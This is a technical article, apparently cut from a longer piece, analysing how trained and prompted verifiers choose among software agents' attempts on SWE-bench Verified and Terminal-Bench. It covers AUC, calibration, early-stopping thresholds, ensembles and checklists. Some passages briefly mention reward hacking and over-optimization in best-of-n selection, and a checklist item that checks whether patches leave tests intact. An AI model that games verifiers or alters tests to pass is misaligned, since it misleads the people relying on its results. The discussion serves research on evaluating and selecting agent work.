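| Survival | 0.65 | 0.62 | 65.3% | 68.7% | 63.6% |
| Survival (strict) and features | 0.69 | 0.62 | 66.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% |
| Survival (lenient) and features | 0.54 | 0.66 | 66.9% | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Survival (regression) and features | 0.51 | 0.62 | 53.6% | 47.5% | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.9% |

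On the 148 tasks where the choice of candidate affects the result, the best verifier reached 73.8%, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Perfect choice would reach 100% on these tasks, so the verifier closed 38% of the gap between random and perfect choice. The gain over all 500 tasks is much smaller, because every choice has the same result on the other 352. An appendix gives 77.8% for the verifier and 73.2% for random choice on the whole benchmark. That 4.6-point gain is consistent with a 15.9-point gain on 148 of the 500 tasks.

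The three survival targets use the same segments, yet their Best@8 ranges from 45.6% to 73.8%. Squared error probably doesn't fully explain the 45.6%, since Cobbe and colleagues found little difference between it and log loss. The team reports one result for each variant, so some of the spread could come from chance in training. If so, the 73.8% is also partly luck, because it is the best result among several variants.

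### From benchmarks to real use

OpenHands says that verifiers trained only on benchmark data do worse than random on real outcomes. For merges, the AUC is 0.48, which is too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance. For survival, the AUC is 0.45, nearly three standard errors below 0.5 on 1,083 test segments, so this verifier does seem to have ranked real work slightly worse than random.

The features suggest how that could happen. The team compared success rates with and without each annotated fault, and the table gives the differences in percentage points.

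| Annotated fault | Real use | Two benchmark datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21 and −21 |
| Insufficient testing | −1 | −21 and −14 |
| Insufficient debugging | +2 | −18 and −15 |
| Misunderstood intention | −5 | −25 and −16 |
| Insufficient analysis | −4 | −15 and −15 |
| Repeating a failed action | +6 | −20 and −19 |

Agents that get stuck in a loop usually fail on benchmarks, but in real use looping was associated with slightly more success, perhaps because users who see the agent stuck step in and finish the job. A verifier trained on benchmarks to penalize loops would then give lower scores to work that reviewers later merge.

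The table also casts some doubt on how much the features help in real use. None of these faults changes the real success rate by more than six points. A user's request to remove or revert the work is associated with a 13-point drop, but it comes after the agent has finished, so a verifier that must score the work before anyone replies can't use it. Adding the features raised the real-outcome AUC only with the strict survival label. With merge labels, the AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The features help most clearly when selecting among candidates on SWE-bench.

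The comparison doesn't isolate the value of real data, because the benchmark-only verifier was also trained on far less data, only 4,238 trajectories. Shum and colleagues also saw selection get worse as candidates were added when they trained on that few, so more benchmark data might have fixed the poor selection on SWE-bench. More benchmark data would be less likely to help with real outcomes if the same faults predict different results in real use than on the benchmark.

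In another experiment, the team used the verifier to choose training data for an agent. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,673 segments, chosen at random, by highest verifier score, or because their code had survived in full. The agent solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified without fine-tuning, 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% after training on the verifier's choices, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had survived. The verifier's choices beat random ones by only eight tasks, and selecting by actual code survival worked better than selecting by the verifier's predictions of it.

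### An AUC of 0.59 and selection below random

On the mixed tasks, the benchmark-only verifier chose a successful attempt 45.6% of the time, 12.3 percentage points less often than random choice. Its AUC on SWE-bench was 0.59, which looks like weak but real skill.

The verifier did worse than random because it tended to rank failed attempts above successful ones at the same task. Best@2 was 49.2%, which is 8.6 points below random. The verifier's choice affects the score only when a pair has one success and one failure. Eight attempts at a task form 28 possible pairs, and at most 16 of them (57%) are mixed in this way, which happens when four attempts succeed. To lose 8.6 points overall, the verifier must have preferred the failure in at least 65% of those mixed pairs.

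The AUC of 0.59 must therefore come from a different set of attempts, apparently a broader one. On that set, the verifier's best precision is 0.69 with nearly every success accepted, so about 69% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 57.9% on the mixed tasks. A broader set includes tasks that every attempt solved and tasks that none did, and recognizing the easy tasks raises a pooled AUC.

Suppose there are three tasks with eight attempts each. All attempts at the first succeed and score 0.9. All attempts at the second fail and score 0.3. On the third, the four attempts by one agent model succeed and score 0.5, while the four by another fail and score 0.6. The 12 successes and 12 failures make 144 success-failure pairs. The verifier misorders only the 16 pairs within the third task, so its AUC is 128/144, or 0.89. But selection only matters on the third task, where the verifier always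 picks a failure.

### From Sonnet to Opus

The invented verifier fails because it scores attempts by the wrong agent model too high, and some of the OpenHands verifiers probably did the same. This table shows the gain over random choice on mixed tasks, in percentage points, first when choosing among four attempts by a single model and then among all eight attempts.

| Training signal | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Both together |
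|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark data only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Survival (strict) and features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Survival (lenient) and features | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Survival (regression) and features | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

The verifier trained on survival alone improved selection among Sonnet's attempts but worsened it among Opus's. The team concludes that it had learned cues specific to one model, and that the features direct a verifier towards faults common to both. The strict version's results fit this account, but the lenient version is still slightly below random on Opus. The differences are also small. Each model has at most 148 mixed tasks, so a gain of 2.6 points is at most four tasks and a loss of 8.1 points is at most 12.

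The last column is harder to explain by better judgment of individual attempts. The regression verifier did slightly better than random within each model's attempts, but lost 12.3 points when the two sets were combined. Selecting from all eight attempts in effect means choosing between the highest-scoring Sonnet attempt and the highest-scoring Opus attempt. Choosing between those two at random would have preserved the small gains, so the verifier must have tended to pick the worse one. This would happen if it generally gave the weaker model's attempts higher scores.

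The best verifier would likewise have gained at most about three points, the average of 3.9 and 2.6, if a coin toss had decided between its favourite attempts from the two models. The other 13 or so points come from choosing between models. The verifier may have judged correctly which model did better on each task, or it may just have recognized the stronger model's style. If the verifiers that lost 12.3 points were in effect always choosing the weaker model, then always choosing the stronger one would gain 12.3 points without judging individual attempts. The team doesn't report that baseline. Someone who runs a single model several times can't benefit from telling models apart, and would probably see gains closer to 3.9 and 2.6.

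Both models come from Anthropic, and both ran in the OpenHands framework, which determines the tools an agent has and the format of its record. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a different framework, mini-SWE-agent, with eight attempts per task by Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B. When a language model judged the attempts by the OpenHands features, its choices solved 58.4% of SWE-bench Verified for Nemotron and 62.0% for Qwen, while random choice solved 58.6% and 64.5%. This was a prompted judge, not the trained critic, so the result shows only that the features don't guarantee good selection by themselves.

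Yao and colleagues also tested an OpenHands critic from 2025, trained on benchmark results. Its developers wrote in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* that they hoped a trained verifier would generalize beyond the benchmark with enough data. With the new agents, the critic stayed within two points of random choice, but it saw only the first 20 to 80 steps of each attempt. SWE-RM, which read complete attempts, gained about three points with each agent, less than half of the 7.6 points that Shum and colleagues report for Qwen3-Coder-Max with 32 attempts.

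Newer verifiers often leave the same question open. Hu and Chong trained and tested their verifier only on attempts by one Qwen model in the OpenHands framework. Even with the model and framework fixed, its accuracy depended on where the tasks came from. It was right on 82% of attempts at SWE-smith tasks but only 62% at R2E-Gym tasks, where always answering YES would have been right 68% of the time.

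Models that give advice may transfer more easily than models used for selection. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a model trained on the work of two agents wrote critiques during agents' runs and raised six agents' success rates by 5.6 to 16.0 points. An agent can test advice and ignore it if it doesn't help, but selection has no such check for wrong scores.

### Stopping at a score of 0.5

Best-of-8 selection always runs eight attempts. With early stopping, the agent makes one attempt at a time, and the user accepts the first that scores above a threshold. The OpenHands team set the threshold at 0.5, allowed up to eight attempts, and reported a gain of 17.7 points over random choice, with 1.35 attempts on average.

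A fixed threshold depends on the scores' actual values, not just their ranking. Suppose that four successive attempts score 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. Best-of-4 selection takes the fourth, while a user who accepts the first attempt above a threshold of 0.5 takes the second. If the verifier halves every score, the ranking stays the same and selection still takes the fourth attempt, but none passes the threshold. If the verifier instead moves every score halfway towards 1, the ranking is again unchanged, but the first attempt scores 0.65 and the user accepts it. For a threshold of 0.5 to accept only attempts that are more likely right than wrong, the scores on either side of it have to be accurate as probabilities.

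Even when a critic's scores are calibrated, 0.5 isn't necessarily the best threshold for accepting an attempt. If an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts, an attempt with a 55% chance of success is worth replacing, provided another attempt takes little time and compute.

Early stopping has its own form of the selection problem. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, a first attempt that scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of success. If the user has already rejected one attempt that scored 0.2, that chance falls to 50%, because the two scores are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. After two such rejections, it falls to 20%.

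The team says that the features lead to better-calibrated scores for these decisions, because the verifier with features needed 1.35 attempts on average and the one without needed 1.76. But the number of attempts depends on how many scores exceed 0.5, whether or not those scores are accurate. A verifier that scored every attempt at 0.99 would need only one. The verifier without features also had the larger gain, 19.1 points. The team reports AUC, precision, recall and selection results, but no ECE, reliability diagram or other measure of calibration.

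The 17.7-point gain is hard to reconcile with the other results. Adding it to the 57.9% success rate for random choice on the mixed tasks gives 75.6%, which is higher than the 73.8% from scoring all eight attempts and taking the best. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the verifier would have to accept about 97% of successes and only 43% of failures to reach 75.6% in an average of 1.35 attempts. A concave ROC curve through that point has an AUC of at least 0.77, but the verifier's AUC on SWE-bench is 0.62.

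The reported precision of 0.70 and recall of 0.98 don't fit either. If they applied at the 0.5 threshold, the verifier would accept about 97% of all attempts and gain about a point, so they probably apply at some other threshold. The benchmark-only verifier has a recall of 0.99 but needed 5.12 attempts on average. A verifier that accepted nearly every success would need at most about 4.5 on average, even on a task where only one of the eight attempts succeeded.

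The appendix figures suggest that a mismatched baseline could explain both results. Over all 500 tasks, a random attempt succeeds 73.2% of the time. If the team measured early stopping on all tasks but compared it with random choice on only the mixed tasks, accepting the first attempt every time would appear to gain 15.3 points. The true gain from early stopping would be 2.4 points (75.6% minus 73.2%). The benchmark-only verifier, which has a reported early-stopping gain of 12.9 points despite choosing worse than chance, would instead lose 2.4 points. This is a conjecture, because the team reports only the differences and not the success rates.

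Whichever baseline is right, the claimed saving needs a correction. The team counts early stopping's 1.35 attempts as 83% fewer than eight. That comparison is fair for best-of-8 selection, but random choice succeeds just as often with a single attempt. Early stopping uses 35% more attempts than running the agent once.

OpenHands has still built thresholds into its product. Its documentation page, *Critic (Experimental)*, labels the feature highly experimental and describes an optional mode in which the agent revises its work if the verifier scores it below 60% or gives any particular fault a probability above 75%. The message to the agent presents the score as a "predicted success likelihood", for example 45.0%. Wang and Smith (2026), in *The Verification Stack*, write that the verifier predicts outcomes with high accuracy on OpenHands' own data, but they don't give a figure.

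Even an accurate percentage could mislead users. If the product uses the strict survival label, 60% is the chance that every line the agent wrote will survive, and the chance that the work is basically sound can be much higher. The product also scores unfinished runs, although the critic was trained on complete segments. To find out what 60% means for its own projects, a team would have to record the scores of finished work and later count how much of it survived.

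## Ways to make selection less dependent on one score

A team with records of past scores and outcomes can use them to convert the verifier's scores into better probabilities. This makes thresholds and stated confidence more accurate, but the same attempt still ranks first. Choosing a different attempt requires extra information, such as the disagreement among several verifiers or a separate check of the patch.

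### Recalibrating the scores

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both start from the logit of the score, $z=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$. They adjust it and turn it back into a probability with σ, the function used in the Bradley-Terry model:

$$r'_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\left(\frac{z}{T}\right), \qquad r'_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(az+b).$$

The developer picks $T$, or $a$ and $b$, to minimize the log loss on labelled attempts that the verifier did not train on. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which helps when an over-trained verifier gives extreme scores. Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a verifier whose scores are all too high. Platt scaling can correct this because $b$ shifts the scores up or down. The base-rate correction for SWE-Gym's balanced training set is the special case with $a=1$ and $b=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

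| Verifier's score | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never falls as the score rises. Suppose attempts scoring about 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 succeed 40%, 60%, 50% and 80% of the time, with the same number of attempts in each group. The dip at 0.8 breaks the assumption, so the method merges the two middle groups and gives both 55%. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. Merging also creates ties, so the developer should still rank attempts by their original scores.

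All three methods produce a single increasing map from old scores to new ones (as long as $a$ is positive), so none of them changes Best@k.

Mapping scores to success rates separately for each agent model can change which attempt is selected. Suppose model A's attempts succeed 50% of the time when they score 0.80, while model B's succeed 70% of the time when they score 0.75. With separate maps, B's attempt ranks first despite its lower score. This might help with the mixed pools of Sonnet and Opus attempts, where some OpenHands verifiers seemed to score the weaker model's attempts too high.

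Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that models need separate thresholds. He used 19 reward models to score two Llama models' answers to mathematics problems. One Llama model had 8 billion parameters and the other had 70 billion. With one threshold for both, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When he set each Llama model's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only nine. The reward models had generally given the larger model's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong.

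Tasks differ in the same way. Iyengar also analysed R2E-Gym's verifier scores for 22 attempts at each of 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A task's average score correlated at 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it. AUC was 0.79 across all attempts and 0.75 within tasks. Some of this verifier's measured skill therefore comes from giving easier tasks higher scores, but most of it remains when comparing attempts at the same task.

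### Fitting the map on winners

A map fitted on all attempts can still be wrong for the winners, so a developer can fit the map to the winners' scores and outcomes instead. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, a winning score of 0.8 corresponded to a 55% chance of success at k = 8 but 73% at k = 2, so each pool size needs its own map.

With 500 tasks and k = 8, this takes 4,000 attempts but only 500 test runs, because only the winners need labels. A developer who has stored 32 labelled attempts per task can draw many subsets of eight from them, but subsets from the same task share attempts, so the amount of independent evidence still depends mainly on the number of tasks. If 50 winners fall in one bin and 75% of them succeed, that rate has a standard error of six percentage points. Platt scaling is therefore probably safer here than isotonic regression.

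The calibration map can also use the losing attempts' scores, for instance by adding their average logit as a term in the Platt formula. The verifier would still choose the same attempt, but a high score among low ones would map to a lower probability of success than the same score among other high ones.

Predicting how well the selected attempts will do without running the full selection is harder. Iyengar used two to six labelled attempts per task to model how R2E-Gym's verifier scored successes and failures, with a separate offset for each task, and then forecast Best@k for larger pools of up to 16 attempts. These forecasts were off by 3.28 percentage points on average, compared with 1.58 points for extending a power law fitted to the measured success rates.

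His method did better at choosing thresholds. When a user submits a random attempt from those that pass a threshold, the best threshold depends on the number of attempts. With a single attempt, requiring a score of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the user had nothing else to submit when the verifier rejected a correct patch. Averaged over pools of one to 16 attempts, a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short of the best threshold, while thresholds set from the labelled sample fell 0.33 points short.

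### Deciding how many attempts to make

A calibrated probability can also tell a user how many attempts a task needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up. This gives 3 attempts at $p = 0.7$ and 14 at $p = 0.2$. If a verifier puts $p$ at 0.4 when it is really 0.2, the user stops after six attempts and has only a 74% chance of a success.

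In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to process reward models, which score unfinished solutions. They calibrated the scores to estimate the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, then used the estimates and their confidence bounds to decide how many solutions to sample. They report a smaller calibration error than the baseline methods, and about the same accuracy with less computation. They also found that this adaptive sampling depended on good calibration. But they tested it on mathematics, not on agents, whose attempts are much longer and can fail from causes that have little to do with reasoning.

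### Penalizing disagreement

An ensemble is a group of verifiers that score the same attempts. A cautious way to combine them is to take their mean score $\mu$ and subtract a penalty for disagreement, usually based on the standard deviation $\sigma$ or the variance:

$$s = \mu - \lambda\sigma.$$

The larger $\lambda$ is, the more disagreement counts against an attempt. In this invented example, $\lambda$ is 1:

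| Attempt | Three verifiers' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.95, 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.84, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.60, 0.75, 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The mean selects A, while the cautious score selects B and would do so for any $\lambda$ above about 0.2. The idea is that verifiers' scores are similar for the kinds of attempt that were common in their training data and diverge on unfamiliar ones, where a single verifier can mistakenly give a very high score. The penalty also lowers the score of a correct patch that fixes the bug in an unusual way.

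The cautious score does not protect against a mistake that every verifier makes. If the third verifier had given A 0.92 instead of 0.62, A would have a mean of 0.95, a standard deviation of 0.02, and the highest cautious score by a wide margin.

Averaging alone has a similar limit. If $M$ verifiers make errors with variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

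In the earlier example, 2.3% of unfamiliar wrong attempts exceeded a score of 2. Averaging scores from four verifiers with independent errors would reduce that to 0.003%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging four verifiers would reduce it only to 0.6%, and averaging an unlimited number only to 0.2%.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a set-up like Gao and colleagues' and found that penalizing disagreement within an ensemble of reward models almost eliminated over-optimization in best-of-n selection. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes. Trained software verifiers may well also share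 many mistakes, since developers often build them from Qwen models and the same few collections of tasks.

### When more judges make selection worse

Different models can make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language models' verdicts on answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

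A majority vote can then make matters worse. Let $T_k$ be the share of correct answers that a majority of $k$ judgments accepts, and $F_k$ the share of wrong ones. With many candidates and a random choice among the accepted ones, the success rate on a task with base rate $p$ approaches

$$\frac{pT_k}{pT_k+(1-p)F_k}.$$

Going from one judgment to $k$ lowers this limit if the acceptance rate of wrong answers grows by a larger factor than that of correct answers, i.e. if $F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1$. On MATH-500, going from one judgment to nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% (a relative increase of about 5%) and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% (about 3%). The limit fell on 61% of the problems, but the measured success rate changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points.

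On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, taking a vote of nine judgments instead of relying on one reduced the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and slightly increased the number of correct answers accepted. Success rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64. The judges' errors on GPQA were evidently less uniform, so a vote could remove more of them.

Weaver, a more elaborate system that merges many weak verifiers into one score, showed the opposite pattern. When Iyengar selected the answer with the highest Weaver score, it reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA it reached about 43%, while a single judgment reached 46% to 49%. A developer therefore needs some labelled data from their own task to know whether a combination helps.

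### A limit on how far selection can go

Huang and colleagues' cautious rule needs only one verifier. It gives each of $N$ candidates a weight based on its score $r_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\,r_i-\lambda)}{\beta},$$

where the user sets $\beta$, and $\lambda$ is a cut-off (unrelated to the ensemble penalty) that makes the average weight equal 1. The rule then draws a candidate at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and a $\beta$ of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.75. The first candidate wins 75% of the time and the second 25%. With a $\beta$ of 0.02, the first always wins, as in ordinary best-of-N.

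Best-of-N can make a particular answer up to N times as likely as it is in a single attempt. For scores between 0 and 1, the cautious rule limits this factor to about $1+1/\beta$ regardless of pool size, which keeps a rare failure that the verifier scores too highly from being selected most of the time.

The earlier example of overrated failures shows what this can achieve. Let 1% of wrong attempts score 1, all other wrong attempts score 0, and correct attempts score 0.9. The columns for the cautious rule give its success rate with a very large pool.

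| Policy's success rate | Best-of-64 | Cautious rule, β = 0.05 | Cautious rule, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 95% | 88% |
| 1% | 25% | 19% | 45% |

Both settings beat best-of-64 on the easier task, but on the harder task a $\beta$ of 0.05 spreads the choice too widely and does worse. The best $\beta$ depends on how rare good attempts are and how large the verifier's errors are, and the user has to estimate both.

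Huang and colleagues prove that the rule doesn't perform worse as N grows, and that with a suitable $\beta$ it achieves the best possible guarantee. In experiments, they found benefits on several tasks and models, but not with software agents. For a pass-or-fail task with a small pool, their analysis suggests that ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close.

### A checklist for each task

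A second way of judging candidates can correct a verifier's mistake if it relies on different evidence. R2E-Gym's hybrid gets this evidence by running tests, but it uses the same verifier scores to shortlist patches and to break ties, so an overrated patch can benefit twice from the same mistake.

Raghavendra and colleagues instead had an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explore the code and write a checklist for each task in January 2026. The checklist covers the scope of the edits, the requirements in the bug report, the integrity of the patch (such as leaving tests intact) and its likely behaviour when run. Each item $i$ has a weight $w_i$ of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-5 then marks the item as met ($s_i=1$) or not ($s_i=0$), and the patch's score is

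$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

GPT-5 reads the bug report, the checklist and the patch, but not the agent's account of its work, so a confident summary can't influence it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the checklist reached 40.6% when selecting from 16 attempts per task by Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 judging patches without a checklist reached 37.1%, ranking by similarity to a patch written by Claude reached 35.0%, and generated tests reached 33.6%. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, random choice solved 39.6% of tasks, GPT-5 without a checklist solved 50.2%, and the checklist solved 54.2%. The ceiling was 65.6%. Writing and marking the checklists cost about 29 cents per task, compared with 52 cents for the generated tests.

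Exploring the code made the checklists more specific. For a bug in the sympy parser, a checklist written without access to the code vaguely described changes to the parts that handle comparisons, while one written with access identified the method and class. Without access, selection was 4.0 points worse for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points worse for Qwen3-Coder. But a correct patch can fail a specific item if it solves the problem elsewhere in the code. The developers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 on Claude's checklists.

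The team also compared a checklist writer with a trained patch classifier. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B on 2,000 of Claude's trajectories to write checklists. They fine-tuned another on 4,696 test-labelled examples to answer YES or NO when given a bug report and a patch. As in SWE-Gym, they took the classifier's score from the token probabilities. The checklist writer led to substantially better selection.

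This doesn't show that checklists beat trained verifiers in general. The classifier didn't read the trajectories, and in R2E-Gym a verifier that read only the patch did five points worse at selection than one that read the full trajectory. The checklist method also had access to the code, and GPT-5 probably marked its results, as in the paper's other experiments, while the classifier had to judge the patches by itself.

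### Simulated test reports

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, used a model called SWE-World to predict test results without running the tests. SWE-World reads the changed files, the patch and the test cases, then writes a simulated test report and a predicted result. It was trained on real test reports, with explanations added by a larger Qwen model. For each patch, the team ran three simulations and averaged the predicted results, breaking ties at random.

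Their agent, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task. Using simulated reports to choose among eight attempts raised this to 70.8%, while a perfect selector would have reached 76.2%. The simulated reports therefore achieved 64% of the possible improvement over one attempt, a larger share than the trained verifiers in SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym achieved with more attempts per task.

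The test cases may explain much of this success. They appear to be the benchmark's own tests, since SWE-World learned to reproduce the official reports. If so, the selection uses information that a person with a new bug doesn't have, and anyone who does have the tests could run them instead of simulating them. Simulation might still be useful where running code is slow or dangerous, but the result would be weak evidence of how well selection works without tests.

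SWE-Master reports the accuracy of the model's predictions as 77.59% and their precision as 71.64% in its text, but swaps the two figures in a table. The table also gives a recall of 71.40%. Together, the three figures imply that 58% of the attempts succeeded if the table is right, or 39% if the text is. The agent succeeds on 58% to 61% of its attempts, depending on its stage of training. If the team measured the predictions on those attempts, the table is more likely to be right, which would mean about 72% of the predictions were correct.

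Written reasons may help a person catch a verifier's mistakes. Hu and Chong also trained their verifier to write an analysis before its verdict. They started with explanations that GPT-5.5 produced by comparing a success and a failure on the same task, then gave the verifier a reward of +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each incorrect one. Under this reward, YES is the best answer whether the verifier estimates a 55% or a 95% chance of success, so the verdict doesn't show how confident the verifier is. Hu and Chong leave testing the explanations and the verifier's practical uses to later work.

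### Averaging over possible ratings

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* needs no verifier training. It has a language model compare two trajectories and rate each on a 20-step scale, using letters so that each rating is a single token. Each trajectory's score is the average of all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, whereas an ordinary judge returns only the most probable rating. If the model gives 18 a probability of 0.5, 16 a probability of 0.3 and 10 a probability of 0.2, the score is 15.8, whereas an ordinary judge would return 18.

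The method then averages again over eight repeated evaluations and three criteria: whether the agent met the requirements, whether the output is correct, and whether the logs contain errors. In tests on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 74.7% of success-failure pairs correctly with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16. Accuracy was 75.2% to 76.4% with a single criterion and 78.3% with all three.

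Averaging over ratings can break ties, but a single evaluation can still favor the wrong candidate. In one case, two agents had to speed up a database query. One checked its result against the original database, while the other used an altered copy and got the query wrong. In 100 evaluations on a five-step scale, an ordinary judge rated the two attempts equally 88 times and the correct one higher 12 times. Averaging over ratings on a 20-step scale removed the ties, but it rated the correct attempt higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times. Repeating the evaluation would usually settle this case correctly, because most evaluations favored the correct attempt.

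On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 made five attempts per task. The average attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, selection reached 86.5%, and perfect selection would have reached 92.1%. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain is three tasks. The 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified came from selecting among three attempts by different models, the best of which solved 76.8% on its own. Selection therefore solved seven more tasks than that model alone, but it required running two others as well.

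The gain was bigger with a larger pool. On Terminal-Bench, a weaker set-up with 20 attempts per task went from 52.6% to 67.4% when the verifier compared every pair of attempts. Comparing each attempt with only nine of the strongest candidates reached 67.1% and took about a quarter fewer comparisons.

### Checking steps before the attempt ends

In October 2026, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Verifier*, retested this method with three attempts by a single model, which also served as the verifier. Their results are in the last two rows:

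| Selection method and candidates | Attempts | Average or single attempt | Selected | Ceiling | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Checklist, Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| Simulated reports, SWE-Master | 8 | 61.4% | 70.8% | 76.2% | 64% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
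| LLM-as-a-Verifier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% |

All the rows are for SWE-bench Verified, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the methods had different candidates and information. The retest cost three and a half to four times as much as a single attempt, mainly because every attempt had to run to the end.

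Zou and colleagues propose checking individual steps instead. Their verifier, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, scores the agent's next action before the agent carries it out. If the score is below a threshold, the agent generates alternatives and carries out the highest-scoring one. The team trained the verifier on 30,000 labelled actions from 6,000 steps. They ran each action to record its immediate result, and GPT-5.6 then compared the actions available at each step.

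With this verifier, MiniMax-M2.7's success rate rose from 75.47% to 77.20%. The system considered alternatives at 3.4% of steps, and total costs rose by 9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the training data, improved from 72.60% to 74.27% at 13% extra cost. The cost figures exclude running the small verifier, and the team chose the threshold for MiniMax on tasks from the same benchmark. The reported uncertainties are about one percentage point, and MiniMax's ranges with and without the verifier overlap.

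Training mainly made the checks more selective. The same model without training raised MiniMax's solve rate to 76.93%, nearly as high as with the trained verifier, but considered alternatives at 12.6% of steps. When MiniMax chose among three of its own actions at every step, it solved 75.27% of tasks, about the same as with no verifier, at more than three times the cost. This may be because choosing at every step gives the judge's mistakes more chances to affect an attempt, but the team didn't test that.

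A step verifier still depends on its own scores. A bad action that scores above the threshold goes ahead without any comparison. The threshold of 0.2 also has the same effect for a new agent only if the verifier's scores mean the same thing for that agent.

### Do the winners' scores match their success rate?

The papers on these four methods measure success after selection, but none of their main measures compares the selected attempts' scores with how often those attempts succeed. Raghavendra and colleagues report an AUC of 0.886 over Qwen3-32B's attempts, which measures ranking. Their checklist score of 0.8 means that a patch met 80% of the weighted items, not that it has an 80% chance of passing. SWE-Master reports prediction accuracy across all evaluated attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* bases its calibration claims on how well scores separate correct attempts from incorrect ones, and Zou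 and colleagues report success rates and costs.

Iyengar comes closest, because he forecast how often the winners would succeed and compared the forecasts with the results. But a forecast of the average success rate can be accurate even if winners that score 0.95 succeed no more often than winners that score 0.7.

Most of these experiments already contain the data for a proper check. Each benchmark run produces one winner per task, with a score and a test result, so a researcher could group the winners by score and count the successes in each group. SWE-bench Verified would provide 500 winners for each method and pool size, but Terminal-Bench V2 would provide only 89. With 89 winners, even the overall success rate would have a standard error of nearly four percentage points, and the rate within any one score group would be far less certain.
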